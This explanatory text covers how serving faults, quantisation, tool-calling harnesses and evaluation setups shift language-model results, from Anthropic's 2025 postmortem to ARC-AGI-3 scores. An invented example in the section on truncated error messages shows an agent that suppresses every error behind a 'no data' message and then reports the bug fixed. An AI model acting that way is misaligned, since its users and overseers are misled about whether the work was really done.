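A measured score can be written as s + b + e, where s is the score under a reference setup, b is a constant effect of the setup in use, and e is random scatter with standard deviation σ. Averaging over n independent runs reduces the scatter to σ/√n but does not change b. If σ is 3 points, averaging 25 runs reduces the scatter to 0.6 points. If a badly converted weights file lowers the score by 2 points, that effect remains however many runs are averaged.

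Averaging repeated runs works only if the runs vary whatever causes the scatter. At temperature zero, on a private machine with a constant batch size, 25 runs may all give the same text and the same error. The DeepSeek model's 9-point variation appeared only because the hardware and batch settings changed. Sampling at a higher temperature makes averaging easier. With 16 sampled attempts at each AIME'24 problem, the model's average score in BF16 had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across six setups. With 64 attempts, the standard deviation was 0.4 points. Tests of agents have further sources of scatter, which a later section covers.

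Averages also matter less to someone making one request than to someone comparing models. If a near-tie between possible next tokens is resolved badly and the assistant deletes the wrong log, another user getting a better command than usual doesn't help the server's owner.

### Compressed weights

Quantisation means storing weights with fewer bits, usually after training. In a simple version, an engineer divides the weights into small blocks and chooses a step size for each. With w for the original weight and s for the step size, the stored version is

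ŵ = s × round(w/s)

Suppose the weights in a block lie between −0.7 and 0.7. Four bits give 16 possible codes, so a step of 0.1 covers the range. Weights of 0.34 and 0.26 both become 0.3. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 35 gigabytes at four, not counting the step sizes. The four-bit version can also run faster, because the hardware has less to read from memory for each token.

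These errors are the same in every run, unlike the effects of batch size, so any harm they do is systematic. LLaDA's steady score in INT8 suggests that eight bits can be enough to preserve average accuracy on a multiple-choice test. It doesn't establish that four bits would be enough, or that eight would be enough for models that write from left to right, which can make further errors after each wrong token.

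Du and colleagues roughly estimate that moving every layer of TinyLlama from BF16 to the coarser FP8 format shifts its final internal vector by about 45 per cent of the vector's length. For a switch between BF16 and FP16, they estimate a shift of 0.4 per cent, but they measured about 1 per cent. The estimates are therefore crude, but the first is more than 100 times the second.

Accuracy tests are also poor evidence about refusals. A benchmark such as PIQA contains nothing that a model ought to refuse, so a stable score doesn't show whether the compressed model still refuses dangerous requests. Whether a model refuses often depends on its first few tokens, since an answer that opens with "Sure" tends to continue differently from one that opens with "I can't". Compression can make the refusing token more or less likely relative to the alternatives, and refusals of borderline requests will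 rise or fall accordingly. Rounding has no inherent bias in either direction, so an operator can find out the effect only by giving the original and compressed models the same harmful and harmless requests and counting the refusals.

### Different companies and faulty chips

When a developer publishes a model's weights, any company with enough hardware can sell access to the model if the licence allows it. Each company chooses a number format, a serving program, kernels and a limit on output length, and may quantise the weights. It also has to apply the chat template, the markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Du and colleagues measured accuracy mostly without chat templates and warn that the models might score higher with them. A company that gets the template slightly wrong could therefore lose accuracy even with a perfect copy of the weights.

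Customers often see little more than the model's name and a price. They can test a company serving the model by sending it a few hundred prompts and comparing the results with those from a trusted copy in the developer's recommended format. Some wording will differ even between two good services. A lower success rate that persists over many runs, or a higher rate of malformed tool calls, suggests a shift in the model's behavior and is worth a complaint.

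Chips can also make mistakes unrelated to rounding. A defect or a stray electrical disturbance may flip one of the bits in a number, and the damage depends on which bit it is. In BF16, flipping the last digit bit of 0.5 gives about 0.504, which is no worse than a rounding error. Flipping the top bit of the exponent gives roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸, which will probably turn the output into gibberish or stop the program. A flip somewhere in the middle is more troublesome, because it can make the answers a little worse without anyone noticing. Error-correcting memory repairs most single flipped bits in storage, but it doesn't check the arithmetic, so a defective core can go on returning wrong sums.

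A flipped bit in a stored weight can shift every answer a machine gives until someone reloads the file, whereas a flipped bit in an intermediate result affects only one answer. If a service has 100 machines and one is faulty, about 1 per cent of requests get worse answers, and the fault will barely change the results of a test that spreads its questions over all the machines.

### Three faults in Claude's serving stack

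In early August 2025, some users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three faults in the company's serving stack that overlapped in time. This account relies on the company's own records, which outsiders can't check, although a company has little reason to invent faults.

On 5 August, a routing error began sending 0.8 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic was preparing for a context window of a million tokens. The share rose after engineers made a routine change on 29 August to the way they spread traffic across machines, and it peaked at 16 per cent during one hour on 31 August. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. The routing was also "sticky", so someone sent to a wrong server was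 likely to return to it with the next message. Some users therefore had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing. Engineers deployed a fix on 4 September, and it reached all the cloud platforms by 18 September.

On 25 August the company deployed a faulty configuration to its TPU servers. A change meant to make them faster occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong in the text. Some people who wrote in English got a Thai or Chinese word in the middle of the reply, and some programmers got code with obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when engineers reversed the change.

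The remaining fault involved a compiler, a program that translates engineers' code into instructions for a chip. Claude's models compute token probabilities in BF16, but part of the TPU natively uses FP32, so the compiler converted some steps to FP32 to save time. As a result, steps that should have agreed on the most likely token sometimes disagreed, and that token could be dropped. Engineers noticed the problem in December 2024, in requests at temperature zero, and added a workaround.

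In late August 2025 they deployed what they believed was a proper fix and removed the workaround, which had been hiding another problem. To save time, the sampler used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens. Its errors should have affected only unlikely tokens, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results, and the most likely token could again be dropped.

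In the log-file example, where `find`, `ls` and `rm` have probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 per cent, removing `find` would raise `ls` to about 73 per cent and `rm` to about 27. The chance of starting with `rm` would triple, even though nothing is wrong with the weights or the scores they produce.

The compiler fault was hard to find because it appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed that it affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and thinks it may also have affected Opus 3 and some Sonnet 4 requests. The company has since switched to the exact method, which is slightly less efficient.

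The same model also behaved differently on different platforms. The token corruption and the compiler fault did not affect Amazon's Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI, two cloud services that sell access to Claude. Misrouting peaked at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and affected less than 0.0004 per cent on Vertex AI. A researcher who tested Sonnet 4 through Vertex AI on 31 August would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

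Anthropic states that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. This is compatible with batch size affecting the text, since batch size has no known tendency to make the text worse. The compiler fault was an exception because it did make answers worse, though only at certain batch sizes.

The company's evaluations missed all this partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still reaches the right answer. They were also too noisy. Suppose a misrouted request succeeded 50 per cent of the time instead of 70. With 0.8 per cent of requests misrouted, the overall success rate would fall by 0.16 points, and in the worst hour by 3.2. A benchmark of 500 questions has a standard error of about 2 points at that success rate, so even the worst hour would be hard to distinguish from chance. Detecting the original misrouting would require a standard error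 of 0.08 points, which takes more than 300,000 questions. The questions would also have to go through the live routing system, because a correctly configured test server would show no loss.

User complaints were the better signal, but they were hard to interpret. The symptoms differed between platforms, and privacy rules limited the engineers' access to the conversations. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine traffic change. Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish a working setup from a broken one, and it plans to run quality tests continuously on the live service. It has also added a check for unexpected characters before each release, which would have caught the stray Thai text.

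## How tools let a model act

The serving stack faults changed the text in Claude's output. When a harness treats part of a model's output as a tool call, a changed token can also change a file or a database record. Early language models had no standard way to make tool calls, and the current method developed from research between 2022 and 2024.

### From worked examples to special interfaces

In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) had Google's PaLM model answer questions by alternating thoughts, actions and observations. The model wrote a thought about what to look up, then an action such as a Wikipedia search. A program ran the search and added the first few sentences of the page to the model's input as an observation. To get this behaviour, the researchers put six worked examples in the model's prompt instead of retraining it.

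On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from at least two Wikipedia pages, the method got 27.4 per cent right. The same model got 29.4 per cent by reasoning without searches, so searching didn't improve the score, but it changed the mistakes the model made. When Yao and colleagues read 50 failed answers from each method, they found invented facts or reasoning in 56 per cent of those produced without searches and in none of those produced with them. But searching brought a new fault, as the model sometimes got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions even though the earlier results were already in its input.

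*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the method's gains in AlfWorld, a text game about household chores, to worked examples that closely resembled the test problem, rather than to the mixing of reasoning with action. Developers kept using the loop despite this criticism because they came to rely more on training models to call tools and less on examples in the prompt.

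Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, showed how a model could produce most of its own training material for this. They had GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion weights, insert possible tool calls into ordinary web text. They then ran every call and kept it only if

L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

L⁺ is the model's error in predicting the following words when it has both the call and its result. L⁻ is the smaller of its errors with the call alone and with no call, and τ is a threshold. In the sentence "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test", `Calculator(400 / 1400)` returns 0.29, which makes "29%" much easier to predict. The test isn't perfect, since a pointless encyclopedia search for "Fast train success" also lowered the error.

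After training on the calls that passed, Toolformer could use tools as it wrote. When it generated the arrow that marks the end of a call, a program paused it, ran the tool, inserted the result and let it continue. On ASDiv, a set of maths word problems, Toolformer got 40.4 per cent right, against 14.0 per cent for GPT-3, which is about 25 times its size. Toolformer couldn't use one tool's result as input to another, or refine a search that returned poor results.

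By 2024 models could work through a long series of commands, but programmers had designed those commands for people. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo on 300 real bug reports from Python projects. The model fixed 11 per cent of the bugs with an ordinary Linux shell and 18 per cent with an interface made for language models, which had its own search, file viewer and edit command.

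Small changes to this interface affected the success rate. The viewer showed 100 lines of a file at a time, and the rate fell to 14.3 per cent when it showed 30 lines and to 12.7 per cent when it showed the whole file. One search tool showed matches one by one, as code editors do for people. The model tended to go through every match, and it did worse with this tool (12.0 per cent) than with no special search tool (15.7 per cent). The interface also reported when a command had succeeded without printing anything, so a silent `find` deletion, like the one in the log-file example, would have produced a message confirming that it ran instead of an empty result.

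*From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) describes such interfaces as transitional and argues that developers should redesign software so that machines can call it directly. A shared standard for tools already makes this partly possible.

### From a tool's description to its result

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the standard for connecting AI applications to tools. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation project, it spares developers from building a separate connection for every tool. The AI application, called the host in MCP, contains clients that connect to servers. These servers offer tools for tasks such as reading files or querying a database.

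Under the Model Context Protocol specification, a tool call proceeds as follows:

1. The client asks a server for its tools, and the harness puts their definitions in the model's input.
2. The model generates a call, for example to a tool named `search` with the argument "otters".
3. The client sends the call to the server, which checks the name and arguments and runs the function.
4. The server returns the result, and the harness adds it to the model's input.

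Tool definitions are text like the rest of the input, and for an unfamiliar tool they are the only information the model has about it. If a description omits the rule that dates must start with the year, many calls will probably fail.

The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification defines two kinds of tool error. If the model generates the name of a tool that doesn't exist, the server returns a protocol error, which means the request itself was faulty. If a service fails or a date is in the wrong format, the server returns an ordinary tool result with a flag named `isError` set to true. Harnesses normally pass tool results on to the model, so its next output can be a corrected call.

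A server can also reply that it needs more information, and the client then repeats the call with the answers attached. Supabase, a database company, wants to use this to ask users to confirm before a query deletes data.

Before the current version of MCP came out on 28 July 2026, a server could keep a session, a record that linked one request to the next. Now each request carries everything the server needs to read it. If a shopping tool has to remember a basket, the server can issue a handle, such as "basket-4127", which the model includes as an argument in later calls. Model Context Protocol (2026) reports that this works better than state hidden in the connection, because the model can see the handle and carry it from one tool to another. However, the task can fail if the model miscopies the handle.

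Servers now list their tools in a fixed order too. If the order changed between requests, the start of the input would change, and the serving stack would have to repeat work it could otherwise reuse.

The MCP project counts nearly half a billion downloads a month of its main programming kits. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) gives a figure of over 400 million, four times as many as at the start of the year. Automated systems download such kits repeatedly, so neither number measures how many people use MCP, but the growth still suggests that use is rising.

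### When the input grows too long

Every tool result makes the next input longer, and the context window is limited. To save space, SWE-agent's harness shortened all but the last five results to a single line each. SWE-agent fixed 18 per cent of the bugs it was tested on this way and 15 per cent with the full history, so old results can make a model perform worse even when they fit in the window.

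Other harnesses summarise older steps. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested one that also searches those steps for the five most relevant passages and limits the input to about 32,000 tokens. On a set of coding tasks with GPT-5.4, it used 9.7 million tokens and cost $22, compared with 18.9 million tokens and $34 for a harness that kept everything. With Kimi K2.6, it also used fewer tokens (44 million instead of 60 million), but it cost more ($30 instead of $24). One possible reason is that many providers charge less for input they have recently processed, and a new summary changes the input from that point on.

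A summary can also lose a detail that matters later. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between full histories, which preserve detail but become unwieldy, and summaries, which use fewer resources but can omit or distort information.

Stored memory is information kept outside the input, in files or a database, and it can outlast a single task. The harness brings parts of it back into the input when they seem relevant. Guo and colleagues observe that agents often fail because the harness saved the wrong things, couldn't find the right ones or treated an old record as current. For example, a note that the tests are in a certain folder will mislead the agent once someone has moved them.

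Another way to save space is to use a sub-agent, a separate run of the same model or a different one, with its own input and sometimes its own permissions. The main model uses it like a tool, sending an instruction and getting text back. A sub-agent might read forty files to find where a program sets its time limit and return the answer in one sentence. This keeps the main model's input short, but leaves nothing in it that would reveal a mistake in the answer.

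### The loop in symbols

Zhang and colleagues describe an agent's run with a few symbols. The state sₜ is what the harness holds at step t, meaning the conversation so far and any stored memory. The harness selects a part of it, c(sₜ), as the model's input. The action aₜ is what the model generates, such as a tool call, and the observation oₜ is what comes back from the execution environment. One step of the loop is then

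aₜ ~ π(· | c(sₜ))

sₜ₊₁ = C(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

π is the model, and the first line means that the sampler draws an action from the probabilities the model computes for that input. C is the harness's rule for updating the state. In ReAct, c(sₜ) was the whole history, but it is much shorter in a harness that summarises.

Suppose the clean-up in the log-file example removed every log because the application had been idle for weeks. The server's owner also has a small program, `report.py`, that prints the average size of the log files. The program now crashes, and the owner types "report.py crashes, please fix it".

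**Step 1.** The state s₁ contains the harness's instructions, the tool definitions and the request, and c(s₁) includes all of them. The action a₁ is a call to run `report.py`. The observation o₁ is an error message, slightly simplified here:

```
Traceback (most recent call last):
  File "report.py", line 8
    print(average(load_sizes("logs")))
  File "stats.py", line 2, in average
    return sum(sizes) / len(sizes)
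ZeroDivisionError: division by zero
```

The harness adds the call and the message to the state, which gives s₂.

**Step 2.** The input c(s₂) now includes the file, the line and the cause. The program divides by the number of log files, which is zero. The action a₂ changes line 2 of `stats.py` so that it returns 0 when there are no files, and o₂ confirms the edit.

**Step 3.** The action a₃ runs the program again, and o₃ is "0". The next output contains no tool call, so the run ends.

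### One truncated error message

Suppose that the harness saves tokens by keeping only the first three lines of any error message. The model, the request, the bug and a₁ are all the same as before. But Python prints the cause on the last line, so c(s₂) shows only that something went wrong at line 8 of `report.py`, which calls three functions and names a folder.

The model might sensibly guess that the folder is missing and use a₂ to add a check that it exists. The folder exists but is empty, and a₃ produces much the same three lines as before. The input now includes a failed repair but no new information about the cause. The next edit might make the program catch every error at that line and print "no data" instead. The crash disappears and the model reports that it has fixed the bug, but the program will now also print "no data" when the disc is failing or when it lacks permission to read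 the logs.

Zhang and colleagues use the term control lag for the number of steps between a harness detecting a fault and the model receiving corrective information. The lag is minimal with the full message, but with the truncated one the information never arrives.

This example is invented, but tests of real agents show similar trouble. In SWE-agent, any attempt at editing had a 90.5 per cent chance of eventually succeeding, which fell to 57.2 per cent after one failed edit. Some of the drop presumably reflects harder files rather than the effect of the failure itself. Zhang and colleagues compared the logs of three harnesses. The simplest returned raw error messages and kept the full history, and models using it often reached a plausible fix but then ran out of steps or lost track of relevant information. A better harness returned structured errors and retried timeouts up to three times,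 but it also differed in several other ways, so the comparison can't show how much the error messages mattered.

### Do memory and error recovery belong to the harness?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adaptation, error recovery and coherence over long tasks are properties of the harness, not the model. They argue that the model has access only to c(sₜ), retains nothing between steps on its own, and can correct mistakes only by using feedback from the harness.

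The harness handles the storage of memory. The weights stay the same during a run, so anything specific to the task has to be in the input or stored somewhere else. It is less clear that the harness controls what gets stored. Many agents can write notes to a file, and the notes the model generates in effect determine what a later step will have to work with.

The claim about error recovery is much weaker. Given the truncated message, a more capable model might recover with the same harness by generating `python report.py 2>&1 | tail -n 1`, which prints only the last line of the output and so reveals the cause. Recovery depends on both the harness and the model, so it makes little sense to attribute it to only one of them. Roughly, the chance of recovery is v × r, where v is the probability that useful information about an error reaches the model and r is the probability that the model then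 repairs the fault. If v is 0.5 and r is 0.6, the agent recovers 30 per cent of the time. A better harness that raises v to 0.9 brings this to 54 per cent, while a better model that instead raises r to 0.9 brings it to 45 per cent.

With ReAct, a model sometimes repeated a step even though the results were already in its input. Training could change how well a model used this loop of acting and reading the results. With prompting alone, the smaller PaLM models did worse with ReAct than with three simpler methods. After Yao and colleagues trained them on 3,000 successful examples, ReAct became the best of the four, although the tools hadn't changed.

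Zhang and colleagues accept that a better model makes fewer errors but argue that the response to an error doesn't improve with the model. Their experiment gives some reason to doubt this, because adding the same checks and recovery features raised one model's score by 9 points and another's by 1.5. Part of that gap could be due to chance, since there were 100 tasks with two runs each.

Their terms also bias the argument. They call the harness the controller, but in control engineering the controller is usually the part that chooses an action in response to a measurement, and the model does that in this loop. The harness is more like the sensors, wiring and logbook, though a plant with bad sensors can fail no matter how good its controller is.

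### Training moves the boundary

Even if the division were clear today, training could shift it. Toolformer moved the choice of when to call a tool into the weights, and Anthropic trains Claude on the exact format of its standard tools. *CUA-SWE* (2026) lists systems trained to use graphical interfaces, such as UI-TARS, which learns to operate software from screenshots. Guo and colleagues describe a wider trend in which developers train models to plan, check their work and recover from errors, tasks that harnesses used to organise. One system in their survey, CAT, gives the model a tool for managing its context, so summarising becomes an action aₜ instead of part of the harness's update rule.

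Zhang and colleagues reply that harnesses have become more complex as models have improved, and that Anthropic redesigned parts of Claude Code's harness instead of removing them. This is good evidence that harnesses won't disappear soon. But people now give agents much longer tasks, so the added complexity doesn't show that a given task needs as much harness as before. Guo and colleagues expect more short-range behaviour to move into the model's weights, while access to the environment, stored state and safety controls remain outside.

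The software around a model, called the harness, has to run commands and save notes, because a file of weights can't do either. Judgement about which command to run or what to note down can move from the harness into the model, and to some extent it already has. A model trained with one set of tools may therefore do worse with another set that is just as good, and neither the model nor the harness alone would explain the difference.

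### Offered, usable and permitted

A harness offers a model a tool by putting the tool's definition in the model's input, but this does not ensure that the model can use the tool well. Schick and colleagues trained models of five sizes to call tools, and those with fewer than about 775 million weights generally did no better with the tools than without them. Even their largest model called the translation tool for only 7.3 per cent of questions in Hindi, compared with 64 to 95 per cent in the other languages.

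The sampler can also affect how often a model uses a tool. When Schick and colleagues let Toolformer begin a call only if the opening marker was the most likely next token, it called a tool for 8.5 per cent of the questions in one set. When the marker only had to be among the ten most likely tokens, it called a tool for all of them. An evaluator who saw only the lower figure might have concluded that the model had hardly learned to use tools.

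A model's performance also depends on whether it is permitted to use its tools. Schick and colleagues also ran Toolformer with the probability of the opening marker set to zero, so that it could never begin a tool call. Its score on the ASDiv maths problems fell from 40.4 to 14.8 per cent, although its weights, and any skill with tools they contained, were unchanged.

In most current systems, the model generates a tool call and the system then either runs it or refuses it. Under the MCP specification, a person should always be able to refuse a tool call, according to a glossary from the software company Zuplo. Requests in the July version of the specification carry the tool's name in a header, so a program between client and server can block a call without reading the rest of the request.

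Removing a tool from a model's list doesn't remove the permission it relied on. If a harness no longer offers `delete_file` but still offers a shell, and the shell runs under an identity that can write to the file's folder, the model can generate an `rm` command and the operating system will delete the file. Conversely, if the administrator has made the disc read-only, a deletion tool will fail even when the model calls it correctly.

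## Capability of a model and capability of a system

It is usually hard to tell how much of an agent's success or failure comes from the model, although some cases are obvious, such as when a deletion tool fails because the disc is read-only. Let B(M, H) be the percentage of a set of tasks that model M completes under harness H, with the rest of the configuration fixed. One test gives one value of B, but people who quote that value often want to know something else, such as how well the model would do with better tools or whether it is better than a rival.

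### Three notions of capability

The word "capability" can mean at least three things:

- Observed performance is the score under one particular harness.
- Best-known performance is the highest score that anyone has got from the model so far, under any harness they have tried.
- Potential performance is the highest score the model could reach with tools that people may build later, within some period and budget.

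For the same tasks and budget, potential performance is at least as high as best-known performance, which is at least as high as observed performance. A test directly measures only observed performance.

Elicitation, the work of finding the prompts, tools and settings under which a model performs best, can make a large difference. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, cites an earlier comparison in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports, with little elicitation and 62.2 per cent with a lot. METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, spent two to three weeks of engineering time tuning harnesses for two models and less on the others. According to Starace, METR treats its published figures as reasonable lower bounds.

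Picking the highest of many scores introduces an error in the other direction. Suppose 20 harnesses all have a true success rate of 60 per cent, and each test has an independent standard error of 3 percentage points. The highest of the 20 scores will average about 65 or 66 per cent. An evaluator can correct for this by retesting the highest-scoring harness on new tasks.

Nobody can measure a model's potential performance, because some of the tools it could use don't exist yet. Before SWE-agent's interface appeared, the 11 per cent GPT-4 Turbo scored with an ordinary shell might have looked like its limit.

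### Which notion a decision needs

Someone who buys a coding assistant needs to know how well it has performed on work like their own, in the configuration they will use. They also need to know how much each completed task costs and how often the system crashes. If the harness fails on one request in ten, a higher laboratory score that excludes failed runs is of little use to the buyer.

Comparing models is harder than comparing systems. A company that plans to write its own harness wants to know which model to build on, and a developer wants to know whether a new round of training has worked. They could run every model under the same harness, but it may use a tool format that only one of the models was trained to use. Or they could give each model the best harness known for it, but that is fair only if people have put similar effort into eliciting each model's capabilities.

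To assess how dangerous a model is, an evaluator needs its best known performance and an allowance for future tools. Someone who misuses a model doesn't have to use the evaluator's harness, and a thief who copies the weights can use them years later with newer tools. Suppose an evaluator sets 50 per cent success on some dangerous task as the unacceptable level, and a model scores 40 per cent under a simple harness. If better elicitation has typically added 15 points on similar tasks, the evaluator can't conclude that the model is below the threshold. A score of 60 per cent under any harness, however, is good evidence that the model is above the threshold.

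### Splitting the variation between model and harness

Zhang and colleagues argue that published comparisons often credit a model with gains that came from its harness. They propose the Binding Constraint Thesis, which is that changing the harness often affects scores at least as much as changing the model. They limit the thesis to frontier models of comparable ability and to long tasks, which involve many steps of tool use, error recovery and context management.

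To test it, they divide the variance of the scores, which is the average squared distance from the overall mean, into three components:

total = model + harness + interaction

The model component is the variance of the models' averages across harnesses, and the harness component is the variance of the harnesses' averages across models. The interaction is the remaining variance, which is large when a harness suits some models better than others.

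Suppose two models have these scores under two harnesses:

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 70 | 65 |
| Model B | 66 | 64 | 65 |
| Average | 63 | 67 | 65 |

Both models average 65, so the model component is 0. Each harness average is 2 points from 65, so the harness component is 2² = 4. Without an interaction between model and harness, both models would score 63 under harness 1 and 67 under harness 2. Each actual score is 3 points from that prediction, so the interaction component is 3² = 9. The total is 13, which matches the average squared distance of the four scores from 65, (25 + 25 + 1 + 1) / 4.

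Model B leads model A by 6 points under harness 1 and trails it by 6 under harness 2. A leaderboard that used only one harness would show a clear winner, but the winner would depend on which harness it used.

Zhang and colleagues also use two simpler measures. The first is each model's variance across harnesses, averaged over the models, and the second is each harness's variance across models, averaged over the harnesses. In the example, these are 13 and 9. Both include the interaction, so the second is 9 even though the model component is 0. The ratio of the two averages is therefore a poor guide to the ratio of the components.

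If each model runs only once under each harness, chance variation can also be mistaken for an interaction between model and harness. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison on medical tasks, addresses this by adding a fourth component for differences between repeated runs of the same model and harness.

### Where the harness made a large difference

In their own experiment, Zhang and colleagues ran three models under three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each. The improved harness handled history and errors better than the minimal one, and the full one also checked the model's work at every step and could go back to an earlier state. The average percentages of solved tasks were:

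| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

The average variance was 18.48 across harnesses and 2.37 across models, a ratio of 7.8. Splitting the variance in the same scores gives about 16.7 for the harness, 0.6 for the model and 1.8 for their interaction. Repeated runs differed by at most one point, so chance can't explain the harness effect.

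The design favoured this result, though. The researchers chose three models that a coding leaderboard had placed within 0.8 points of each other, so the model component was likely to be small. They also deliberately made the weakest harness bare. Without that harness, the ratio falls to about 3.3, which is still a clear harness effect. They count six ranking reversals in nine comparisons, but three of these depend on a lead of half a point, or one more task solved in one of the two runs.

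Zhang and colleagues also cite results on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of coding tasks, from a leaderboard by Morph, which sells tools for coding agents. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9 per cent of the tasks under a standard harness called SEAL and 55.4 per cent under Claude Code. The six leading models differed by only 4.9 points under SEAL, so changing the harness for one model had about twice the effect of changing the model. However, Anthropic builds both Opus and Claude Code, and the other five models might have gained as much from their own developers' harnesses, or much less. Many of the tasks were also faulty. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report repairing or removing 480 of the 731 public tasks, often because the tests checked for things the instructions never mentioned.

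A model's scores can differ even more between harnesses when one is a poor fit for the task. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a research project that compares agents on many benchmarks, tested models on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68 per cent with SWE-agent, a harness built for such tasks, and 34 per cent with a general-purpose harness. GPT-5's score fell from 46 to 12 per cent.

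Starace tested harnesses on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for a general assistant that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The experiment covered five models and three harnesses:

- a ReAct loop, in which the model plans and acts by turns
- a harness with separate planner, actor and rater roles, all played by the same model
- a harness in which the model writes a full plan before it can use any tools

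Claude Opus 4.7 got 56 per cent of the harder questions right with ReAct and 84 per cent with the three roles. GPT-5.5's scores on those questions varied by only 6 points across the harnesses. The harness with a written plan produced the best result on the harder questions, 86.0 per cent with Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $0.23 per correct answer. With Claude Haiku 4.5 on the easier questions, the same harness produced only 22.6 per cent, well below the other two.

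Starace had predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the harness. Among the Claude models, this was true on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst harness was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so Opus, the strongest model, was the most sensitive.

The 28-point gap for Opus excludes many attempts that failed because of a fault in the exchange with Anthropic's servers, mostly under the two structured harnesses. If those attempts count as wrong answers, the gap is 14 points. The 28-point figure is more useful to an evaluator interested in what Opus can do, but the 14-point figure is more useful to a buyer whose product would have the same fault. The ReAct harness also had different tools. It had a full web browser instead of a search tool, and it lacked a text editor. Opus gained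 almost equally from the two structured harnesses, which shared one set of tools, so the tools may account for much of the gap.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. Players have to work out the goal and rules by trial and error, and their scores depend on how many actions they need compared with people. On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, the benchmark's makers published two scores for the model, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent.

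ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the two scores came from different harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which replaces a long history with a shorter version.

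The two headline scores also came from different settings for reasoning effort. The full results allow a fairer comparison:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum effort, changing the harness added 36 points and cut the cost of the test from $26,098 to $17,332. The effect of effort also depended on the harness. Going from low to maximum effort added 45 points under the Standard harness, but under the Provider Adapter all six settings scored within about 3 points of each other. This is partly because a score of 97 per cent leaves hardly any room for improvement.

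OpenAI had described the likely mechanism in July, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the same benchmark. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it generated about a sixth as many output tokens.

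OpenAI has a commercial reason to recommend its own interface, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra supported the recommendation. These features aren't enough to solve the games, since Sol had them too and still scored below 40 per cent. The two models' results with these features come from different sets of games, so it is uncertain how much the models differ.

News reports often compare Astra's score of 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and acknowledges that TNW's own coverage made the same comparison. Under that harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent. About 55 points of the apparent 92-point gain remain when the harness stays the same, which is a very large improvement in the model.

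Both of Astra's scores are valid, but for different purposes. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different developers and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model performs with its provider's own context features. The 62.7 per cent score would have been seriously misleading in a danger assessment.

### Where the harness mainly changed the cost

Other experiments found much smaller effects on success rates. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models under three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48 per cent with Goose and 50 per cent with both OpenCode and OpenHands. MiniMax M2.5 solved 38 per cent with Goose and 46 per cent with the other two. With so few tasks, even the 8-point difference could be due to chance. A separate breakdown in the paper lists slightly fewer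 solved tasks for several model-harness pairs, which would make the largest gap 10 points.

The difference in token use was far larger. With Qwen, Goose used about 28,000 tokens per solved task and OpenCode used about 1.15 million, roughly 40 times as many, although the two harnesses took similar numbers of turns. The ratio with MiniMax was about the same. However, the figure for Goose looks suspiciously low. It is around 750 tokens per turn, which is very little for a harness that has to send instructions, tool definitions and the conversation history. Vats and Golev defend the ratio because Goose reports total tokens, but they also name differences in accounting as one likely cause. Goose may well be cheaper, but the factor of 40 should be treated with caution until someone compares the actual bills.

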